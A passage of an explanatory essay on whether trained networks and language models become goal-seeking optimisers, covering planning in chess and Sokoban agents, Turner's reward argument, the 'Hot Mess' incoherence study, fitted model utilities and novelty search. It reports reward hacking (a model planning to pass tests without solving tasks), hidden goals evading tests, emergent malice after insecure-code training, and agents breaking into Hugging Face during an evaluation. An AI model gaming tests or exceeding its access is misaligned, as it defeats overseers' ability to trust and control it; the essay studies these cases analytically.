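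Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have chosen the winning move after an earlier layer but ended up choosing a different move, usually a quieter one. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's own estimate of its winning chances was higher for the right move than for the one it chose. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity in a late layer so that the opponent's threats counted for less, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

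The training objective doesn't explain these failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the right move. The network seems to have learned a general preference for safe play, which helps in most games but fails in puzzles that need a sacrifice. If its goal were simply to win, we would expect it to play the move its own estimates favour. Look-ahead is better described as one of several processes that affect the move.

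### Plans for moving boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner usually makes the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a small network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in search or model of the rules.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares. To test whether the network uses these routes, they built levels with a short way and a long way, and changed the network's activity to represent the long one. When they changed the last layer's activity, the agent walked the long way in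 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

The plans can reach quite far. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before pushing a box, and that its plan changes faster while it circles. They found no sign that the network scores several plans and picks the best, but they had low confidence in this negative result.

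*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, traces the process through the network's weights. They found connections that extend a route one square at a time. When a route hits an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases it, and when two routes leave the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, and that its objective differs slightly from the reward. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, but the activity that represents a route doesn't depend on the route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that one connects to the box first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

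Whether this meets the 2019 definition is debatable. The network builds routes, rejects some and chooses between others, which is a kind of search. But its preference for short routes comes from how fast they grow, not from an objective it represents. We also can't tell from the experiments how far the goal extends. The agent may have learned to put boxes on squares that look a certain way, like the agent that goes to red things, and it plans only for the puzzle in front of it.

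### Planned rhymes and learning from examples

Language models produce text one token at a time, which doesn't obviously require a plan. But models learn their strategies during training instead of having developers choose them, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains. Anthropic's researchers examined their model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote rhyming couplets. If the first line ended in "night", for example, they could detect activity representing possible rhymes, such as "light", at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed one rhyme at that point and added another, the model ended the line differently.

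Later work makes this look less general. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, studied three families of models and could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three. But only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information to produce the rhyme. *What's the Plan?* reports that researchers can change the rhyme in many models by altering their activity. This is weaker evidence of planning, because a model might follow a plan inserted by researchers without normally making one itself.

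*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, under which the representation of a planned word must affect both that word and the words leading up to it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a representation of "accountant" can make a model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. A model that picks a last word and writes towards it has a target, but only for one line, and none of these experiments shows the model comparing whole lines to find the best.

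In-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its input without any change to its weights, may be another form of search inside language models. If the input pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, the model may pair 3 with 6. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that the network does this by running gradient descent as it processes the input.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose we want to fit *y* = *wx* to the two examples, starting from *w* = 0. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error gives

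*w* = step size × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 6. We can get the same prediction without calculating *w*:

0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6

In this version, each earlier answer, 2 or 4, is weighted by the product of its own *x* and the new *x*. This is a simplified form of attention, the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. A single simplified attention layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and the paper reports evidence that trained networks do this. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) proposes the stronger hypothesis that training a model to predict the next token creates such an optimiser within it.

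One objection is that the layer's calculation can be described perfectly well as a weighted sum of earlier answers, without mentioning a search. The 2022 paper says its results, which come from simplified networks, are likely to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple learning tasks but very limited for complex ones, and calls for better ways to distinguish mesa-optimisation from other kinds of in-context learning. Real language models also often answer differently when the examples are in a different order, whereas a gradient step on the whole set gives the same result in any order.

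Even if the hypothesis is right, the objective is to predict well from the examples in the input. A model could minimise its prediction error without any aim for the world outside the text, so Taufeeque and colleagues say that this kind of mesa-optimisation doesn't amount to acting as an agent.

### What reward does to a model

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce reward optimisers, although people often assume that a program trained on rewards will come to seek them. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward.

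He starts from what the training algorithm does. Suppose a cleaning robot picks up a piece of litter with probability *p*, which depends on a single weight *w* through *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−*w*</sup>). After the robot picks something up, a standard method changes the weight like this:

new *w* = old *w* + step size × reward × (1 − *p*)

If *w* starts at 0, *p* is 50%. With a step size of 1, a reward of 1 raises *w* to 0.5 and *p* to 62%. A second reward raises *p* to 71%. Unlike the camera picture, the reward isn't one of the robot's inputs, so the robot can become very good at picking up litter without representing the reward.

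Reward then strengthens whatever calculations led to the rewarded action. At first these are likely to be about litter, such as "if there is litter in front, reach for it". Over time, the robot learns to recognise litter better and to plan how to collect it, and it may come to aim at clean floors. Suppose it then discovers that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any calculation about getting reward. A robot that aims at clean floors has a reason to leave the button alone, because the extra rewards would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning.

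Although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it favours agents that aim at reward no more than agents that aim at anything that always accompanied it, such as clean floors. He adds that the theorems guaranteeing that some algorithms will eventually find the policy with the most reward typically require the agent to keep trying every action. A real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

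Turner later added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as in the robot example. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees with him and thinks that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, supports Gwern's view. It chooses moves by searching for positions from which it predicts a win, and it is rewarded for winning. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, would also maximise reward, but he doesn't expect real systems to resemble it.

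Language models are a harder case. Developers train them with policy-gradient methods, so Turner's note doesn't exclude them. But unlike the robot, a language model has read about rewards, tests and examiners before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason from the start about what a grader will check. If such reasoning earns more reward, training will strengthen it. Turner says that an agent that already acts to get reward will tend to do so more, and that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model.

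Models do sometimes reason this way. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a reasoning model, during training on programming tasks, wrote out plans to make the tests pass without solving the problem. This looks like half of Turner's definition, since the model chose the reward over the task. But passing the tests always brought the reward, so the model may have been aiming at passing the tests. To find out which it was aiming at, researchers would have to give it a way to increase the reward while the tests still failed. Turner's argument still shows that training on reward need not produce a reward optimiser. But if a model can work out how people will score it, the argument gives less reason to expect that the model won't act on that knowledge.

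### People and natural selection

Evolution is Turner's main example of how selection for one thing can produce an aim at another. To a first approximation, natural selection favours whatever increases fitness (a later section discusses whether it maximises fitness). Yet few people try to have as many descendants as they can. If men aimed at fitness, they would compete to donate to sperm banks. People want things that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as sweet food, friends and sex, even where those things no longer help. Evolutionary psychologists say that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

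Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as the base optimiser and human brains as mesa-optimisers with objectives of their own. Most plants, by contrast, have only rules that selection shaped in advance. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an analogy that would not survive intense scrutiny. Evolution differs from gradient descent in that it selects DNA, which affects brain structure only indirectly. This favours brains that can be specified by a short description, and a general ability to search may be one way to compress a lot of behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, so it favours such compression less.

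Another difference is that people learn most of their goals from feedback during their lives. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states that an agent steers towards from the measure of success that shapes the agent. With few exceptions, such as suckling, people aren't born aiming at particular states. A child's learning is therefore a better comparison for training than evolution is, although people keep learning while they act and most trained models don't.

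Our ancestors also couldn't have aimed at genetic fitness, because nobody had the concept, whereas a language model can describe its own training method. Developers can also test a model and change its training if it seems to have the wrong objective, which natural selection can't do. These differences don't affect Turner's logical point, which needs only one counterexample. But they mean we can't use the human case to estimate how often a trained model's objective will differ from the one its developers used.

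### Models as predictors of characters

A base model is trained only to predict text, so its objective may have nothing to do with what the text is about. *Simulators*, an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compared such a model to the laws of physics. Physical laws determine how a scene develops but have no goals, even if people in the scene do. Similarly, a language model can continue a speech by a tyrant and then one by a saint without sharing the aims of either.

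Murray Shanahan and two colleagues developed a similar view in *Nature* in 2023, describing a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has usually chosen an object, but a language model may not have. If you regenerate its final answer, it can name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier answers. On this view, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows the range.

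More recent versions offer explanations of what later training does. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. One explanation is that the training changed which character the model plays, since someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic set out a general account of this kind, the persona selection model. On this account, models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Any goals would then belong mostly to the assistant character.

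However, separating the predictor from the character may not remove the goal-seeking. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting what people will do might require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another. For instance, a model can't reliably predict the next move in a transcript of a strong chess player's game without some way of finding good moves. It might then use the same process for other purposes.

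Leela's network provides some support for this, because its developers trained it to predict the choices of a search program and it learned to look ahead. But it drops the winning move in some puzzles, which suggests that it only partly reproduces the program it predicts. A model could also predict many goal-seekers without planning, because people often act from habit, and their next sentence may depend more on grammar than on what they want.

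If a model carries out goal-seeking calculations for its characters, the distinction between the model and the character matters less in practice. A model that plays a determined fraudster and has access to a bank account can send real money. The simulator view still gives a reason to expect the goal to disappear when the role changes, whereas a goal of the model's own would remain. Reinforcement learning may weaken that reason, because it changes the weights according to how well the character does on a task rather than how well the model predicts text.

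## Whether language models act like optimisers

Like AlphaGo's policy network, a model can behave as though it were maximising something without searching as it runs. So language models might act like optimisers even if researchers never found a search inside them. According to an old argument, any sufficiently capable agent will act like an optimiser, because others can exploit an agent that doesn't.

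### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off. Tom fell for one when he paid three pennies to get back the banana he started with. A trader who repeated those trades with him a thousand times a day would make £30 daily. Tom can protect himself by ranking the fruits consistently. Philosophers have devised similar traps for agents that break the other conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent that meets all of those conditions behaves as if it maximises expected utility.

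We learn little from this conclusion, since Shah's twitching robot also maximises a utility function. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that the conclusion even follows, arguing that an agent can avoid money pumps without having a utility function.

Suppose Anna has a job offer in Oslo at £50,000 and can't say whether she would rather have a job in Lisbon. If the Oslo salary were cut to £49,000, she still couldn't say. No utility function fits these preferences, because she has no common measure for the two jobs. A recruiter could now persuade her to swap the Oslo offer for Lisbon, and then Lisbon for Oslo at £49,000. She would lose £1,000 a year without ever accepting an offer she liked less than the one she held.

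Anna can avoid being exploited by following the rule of never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. She then refuses the second swap, even though she still can't compare the two cities. The rule only works if she remembers what she turned down, so a language model that starts every conversation without a record of earlier ones couldn't follow it across conversations. But the example shows that an agent can be hard to exploit without being a maximiser. Experiments are needed to find out how consistently language models behave.

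### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

*The Hot Mess of AI* tests the idea that more intelligent systems are less consistent. The idea comes from a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers. Volunteers drew up a list of 60 animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

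The survey asked about coherence in several ways at once, including how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour and how much the entity undermines itself. A commenter on RobertM's LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), points out that these two are different. A thermostat is easier than Google to describe with one simple goal, but that may be because Google has more complicated aims, not because it undermines itself.

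For the new paper, Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Incoherence is then

incoherence = variance ÷ error

The measure, called "error-incoherence" in the revised paper, is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are purely random.

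Suppose two unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program, score an agent's code. For each test, the error is the share of runs that fail it, bias² is the square of that share, and variance is the rest. Two agents with the same average error can then have very different incoherence:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes one test and never the other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
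| Passes each test in half of its runs | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With a single test, the incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that passes nine times out of ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance, so its incoherence is 0.9. An agent that always fails has an incoherence of 0. A high value therefore doesn't mean an agent is bad at the task.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

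Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and used the open Qwen3 models to compare models of different sizes. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real programming problems (SWE-bench), and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every run, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

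The clearest result is that errors were less consistent on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could reflect difficulty, since models usually reason for longer about harder questions. So Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question, separating those with more reasoning than the median from those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer runs. The same was true of programming runs with more actions.

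Instructing a model to reason for longer, by contrast, improved performance and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence, because it lowers variance without changing bias. For example, if a model's answers have a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, its incoherence is 0.8. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04, so the incoherence falls to 0.5. However, an agent that has already acted, for example by deleting a file, usually can't go back and average several decisions.

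Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate throughout, and their remaining errors on easy questions were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors tended to be less consistent, though the trend was noisy. Two other families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, mostly followed the same pattern on general knowledge, but Llama 3's errors on the hardest questions did not become less consistent with size.

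### Networks trained to imitate an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser. They recorded 20,000 runs of a program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each network learned to predict the program's next step from the program's current position, writing the numbers digit by digit as a language model writes text. Then they let the networks take 2,048 steps of their own from new starting points.

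Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. This experiment is easier to interpret than the others because its objective is known. But it gave the networks only one objective, so it can't show how often a network would learn a different one. The variance also differs from that in the other experiments. The networks always wrote the most probable digits, so the variance measures differences between starting points, not between repeated runs.

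They think we should expect results like these because language models are dynamical systems, and very few dynamical systems optimise anything. They say that the optimisers of a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means roughly that a system picked at random has no chance of being one, just as a direction picked at random has no chance of being exactly north. They add that small deviations build up over a long run unless something corrects them.

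RobertM objects that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic are just as rare, yet training has produced them. This seems right, because developers don't pick systems at random, and they work hard to make models complete long tasks. Optimisers are rare enough that a model won't become one by accident, but Hägele and colleagues say only that we shouldn't expect it without considerable effort. It is more useful to ask whether training will first produce a reliable optimiser or the right goal.

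### Whether the measure supports the conclusion

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM mainly objects that the paper's meaning of "incoherence" differs from the ordinary one. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which rarely makes a mistake but has an incoherence of almost 1. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything has an incoherence of 0. A commenter adds that a perfect poker player has to bluff unpredictably, so the measure could count good strategy as noise.

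Incoherence can also rise as models improve. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 0.3, and a new one has a bias² of 0.02 and a variance of 0.08. Error falls from 0.8 to 0.1, but incoherence rises from about 0.38 to 0.8. In everyday language, most people would call the new model more coherent. One of the researchers replied to RobertM that the word had caused a lot of confusion, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence.

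The measurements could easily have come out the other way, so the main result isn't trivial. Another commenter calls it trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes and mistakes are a matter of variance, but a mistake that a model makes every time adds to bias. On a single unit test, a lower pass rate even means lower incoherence.

A better objection is in *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*. For many questions, a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. Longer runs would then vary more because of the questions, not because long reasoning makes a model less consistent. The results on reasoning budgets fit this explanation, since telling most models to think for longer slightly reduced their incoherence. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also points out that a single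 ratio combines kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The strongest reason to doubt the forecast is the limit on what the experiments could detect. To measure bias, someone has to know the right answer and the model has to get it wrong. RobertM points out that a model with a hidden goal might give the right answers during testing, in which case the goal wouldn't appear in the measured bias. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the score and what people wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, it will come to dominate the error as models improve, because a better model will pursue the wrong score more accurately.

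A commenter defends the forecast by arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to achieve that goal, and so would fail in the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not both very capable and pursuing the wrong goal. The inference is reasonable, though the commenter calls the evidence extremely weak.

Hägele and colleagues did the research in summer 2025, and developers have since released far more capable models. We would need the same measurements on those models to know whether the trend with longer reasoning has continued.

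### Whether models have consistent preferences

Another way to look for an optimiser is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each question many times and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

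They then fitted a utility function to the choices. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose *x* over *y* with probability

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>*x*</sub> − μ<sub>*y*</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>*x*</sub>² + σ<sub>*y*</sub>²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the input is 1 and the probability is 84%. If no such numbers predict the choices well, the model has no consistent ranking.

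Larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a circle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce circles in 25% of sets. But a program that always chose the option that comes first in the alphabet would produce none, so consistency alone doesn't show that a model values anything. Mazeika and colleagues' other tests therefore matter more.

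In one test of uncertain outcomes, larger models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average of their utilities for the possible Democratic winners, weighted by each candidate's chances. An alphabetical rule wouldn't produce this. In another test, larger models tended to value a situation according to the good or bad results it was likely to lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

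The most widely alarming results are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices imply a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country:

utility = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

An exchange rate from this curve can make a weak preference look extreme. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for two countries, and *b* is 0 for the first and 0.23 for the second. Ten lives in the first country then have the same utility as one in the second, because 0.1 × ln 10 is about 0.23. But if the two variances add up to 1, the model would choose one life in the second country over one in the first only 59% of the time. The ratio is large mostly because the model responds so little to the number of lives. A ratio like GPT-4o's could reflect a strong preference or this weak response to numbers, and we have to look at the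 choices themselves to tell which.

### Disputes about the preferences

Models also gave consistent answers to this kind of question in later work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic. But the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do. This matters because an optimiser has to act on its preferences as well as state them.

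The form of the question may also create some of the consistency. A model that has to reply "A" or "B" can't say that it has no preference, or that it can't compare the options, as Anna would. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' scores on cultural values change with the format and wording of the questions (cited in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, 2026). Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, which removes the effect of order but not all the others.

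Asking a model for amounts of money tests its consistency more strictly than asking it to choose between options. If a person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, she should pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. If a model estimates that she would pay only £4, no single utility function reproduces all three answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests models with such comparisons and concludes that one utility function can't faithfully summarise their answers. However, the models were asked to judge what a user would want, so the inconsistency may be in their estimates of the user's preferences rather than in any preferences of their own.

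*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation for some inconsistencies, which is that a single model may switch between several rankings. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

A, B, C  
B, C, A  
C, A, B

Suppose that each time a language model chooses between two options, it uses one of three rankings, picked at random with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Each ranking is consistent, but the model's usual choices form a cycle. This would make sense if a model can play different characters with different tastes. A single utility function would then describe the model poorly, even if each character had its own utility function that described it well.

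Mazeika and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. A model's average preferences could form an entirely consistent ranking even if it chose the higher-ranked of two outcomes only 70% of the time. Fitting a utility function averages out this variation, whereas the incoherence ratio measures it. For someone who relies on a model for one irreversible decision, the variation may matter more than the ranking.

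### Measuring how strongly a system pursues a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, proposes a way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, based on its behaviour. It builds on Dennett's intentional stance. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, compares two predictions of the system's decisions. One assumes the system tends to choose actions with high utility but sometimes makes mistakes, at whatever rate fits best. The other assumes it chooses at random.

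Suppose a mouse can turn left or right and the cheese is always on one side, which changes from trial to trial. If the mouse always turns towards the cheese, the goal predicts every turn, and the score is 1 bit per decision. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is

1 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits

A mouse that turns towards the cheese half the time scores 0, and one that makes one mistake in five scores almost three quarters less than one that makes none. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, which avoids the problem of scale in Wentworth's definition. The score is also 0 if the system's decisions can't affect the utility.

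But random choice is an easy baseline to beat. A thermostat that always heats a cold room would score as well per decision as the perfect mouse, because the measure doesn't test whether a simple mechanical rule would predict its behaviour just as well. Researchers also have to specify the available decisions, their effects and the goals to consider, which is much harder for a language model with access to a computer than for a mouse with two exits.

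*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tests language models' effort separately from their ability. The researchers gave each model a goal, such as building a tall tower from blocks whose heights it could measure only imprecisely. They also tested the necessary skills on their own and calculated how well the model could do if it used them fully. For example, a model might measure a block several times and take the average when that is the whole task, but measure each block only once when building a tower, and so build a lower tower than it could have.

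Most models fell short in this way, by a fairly similar amount across tasks, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. This is evidence that the models don't fully optimise even for goals that people state explicitly. It is also a reason why failure on a task is a poor guide to a model's goals, since the model may lack the skill or may have it and not use it.

### Completing longer tasks

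A commenter on RobertM's critique finds it absurd to suggest that AI is becoming less coherent when companies compete to build agents that can work on a task for longer. METR, which tests AI systems, measures this progress in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR estimated a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026. METR warns that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks.

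We can estimate what this requires. Suppose that a task consists of one-minute steps, that each step has the same chance of going wrong, and that a single error ruins the whole task. To finish a task of three and a half minutes half the time, a model needs to get each step right about 82% of the time. For a 16-hour task, which has 960 steps, it needs

0.5<sup>1/960</sup> ≈ 99.93%

Real agents don't have to be this accurate at every step, because they can run their code, see that it fails and try again. When they do, they are recovering from disturbances on the way to a target, as an optimising system does on Flint's definition. A model that completes long tasks must therefore be much better than earlier models at avoiding errors or recovering from them.

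This is compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results, which concern the failures that remain. An agent that completes half of all 16-hour tasks might succeed at each task in half of its attempts, or it might always succeed at half of the tasks and never at the others. Its time horizon would be the same in both cases, but its incoherence on a simple pass-or-fail measure would be 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. The time horizon also measures how long a person would need for the tasks, and an agent may work on them for a much shorter time.

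During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In its August 2026 investigation of the incident, METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them, which suggests they were persistently pursuing a score.

Both kinds of evidence come from agents that people had given a task and a way of scoring it. An agent that works hard for one score may work just as hard for a different one. To find a goal that belongs to the model rather than the task, researchers would have to give the same model many unrelated tasks and check whether it kept departing from instructions in ways that served the same goal.

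## Search without a fixed objective

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were pursuing a score that people had set for them. Some researchers think a fixed score can hinder progress on the hardest problems, and they design searches that don't use one.

### Why ambitious goals can mislead

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that objectives work badly for ambitious goals because the steps that lead to such a goal often don't resemble it. For example, engineers built early electronic computers out of valves, which inventors had developed for radio. A committee in 1910 that scored inventions by how fast they did arithmetic would have given the valve zero and probably funded better mechanical calculators.

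Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like moving away from the goal. They call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that follows the objective is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Engineers can get round this by rewarding each intermediate step, but only if they already know the steps. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful its gradient is as a guide.

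Examples like the valve are easy to find in hindsight. People have also reached ambitious goals, such as landing on the Moon, by aiming at them, so we can't judge from a few examples how common the problem is. Lehman and Stanley therefore tested their idea in simulations.

### Novelty search

Their method, novelty search, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In the maze experiments, each candidate was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot. The robot had six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The method works like this:

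1. Let each robot drive for a fixed time and record its behaviour descriptor, which in this case is the point where it ends up.
2. Find the *k* nearest points among those of the current robots and of an archive of earlier ones.
3. Calculate the robot's novelty, which is its average distance from those *k* points.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Copy the networks of the most novel robots, with random changes, and repeat.

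In symbols, if *d*₁ to *d*<sub>*k*</sub> are the distances to the nearest points,

novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*<sub>*k*</sub>) ÷ *k*

Lehman and Stanley used squared distances for the maze. Suppose *k* is 2 and earlier robots finished at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). A robot that reaches (2, 2) has a squared distance of 1 from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. A robot that reaches (5, 4) has squared distances of 18 and 20, so its novelty is 19. The second robot's network is more likely to have descendants, whether or not (5, 4) is closer to the goal. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

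For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program with the same settings but selected robots for finishing close to the goal. They also ran it with random scores. Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal, and in the hard maze the robots first had to explore places with much worse scores. Each method had 40 runs:

| Robots selected for | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
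|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Random scores | 21 | 4 |

In the hard maze, selecting robots for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random, because the robots collected in the dead ends. Even in the medium maze, this method took about 56,000 robot trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search.

Novelty search also did better than selecting for distance with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. Untrained robots fall over, so selecting for distance can favour the ones that fall furthest. Novelty search doesn't reward falling in a familiar way, and once it has tried the ways of falling, the remaining new behaviours involve staying upright.

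Novelty search doesn't use the location of the goal, but the people who chose the descriptor knew that solving a maze means reaching a place. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could have the same description. The search still worked with a much more detailed descriptor, which recorded 200 positions along each robot's path. So the descriptor contains some of the knowledge about the task that an objective would otherwise supply.

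### When an objective does better

Lehman and Stanley then removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could be novel by driving ever further into empty space. Novelty search solved this maze in 5 of 100 runs and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2, a difference that is not significant. They expect similar trouble with tasks such as classification, where there are few limits on how solutions can differ. For example, a network that labels ten thousand photographs can always be novel by mislabelling them in a new way.

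An objective works better than novelty search when its gradient leads to the goal. The toy network with the loss (*w* − 3)² reaches 3 quickly by gradient descent, while novelty search would try −50 and 900 because no earlier network had used them. An objective is also better for improving a rough solution, since novelty search doesn't tend to refine what it finds. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to tune it. They describe a later replication of the maze experiment in which novelty alone found solutions fastest, but combining it with the objective gave more exact ones. They warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general.

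### What counts as open-ended

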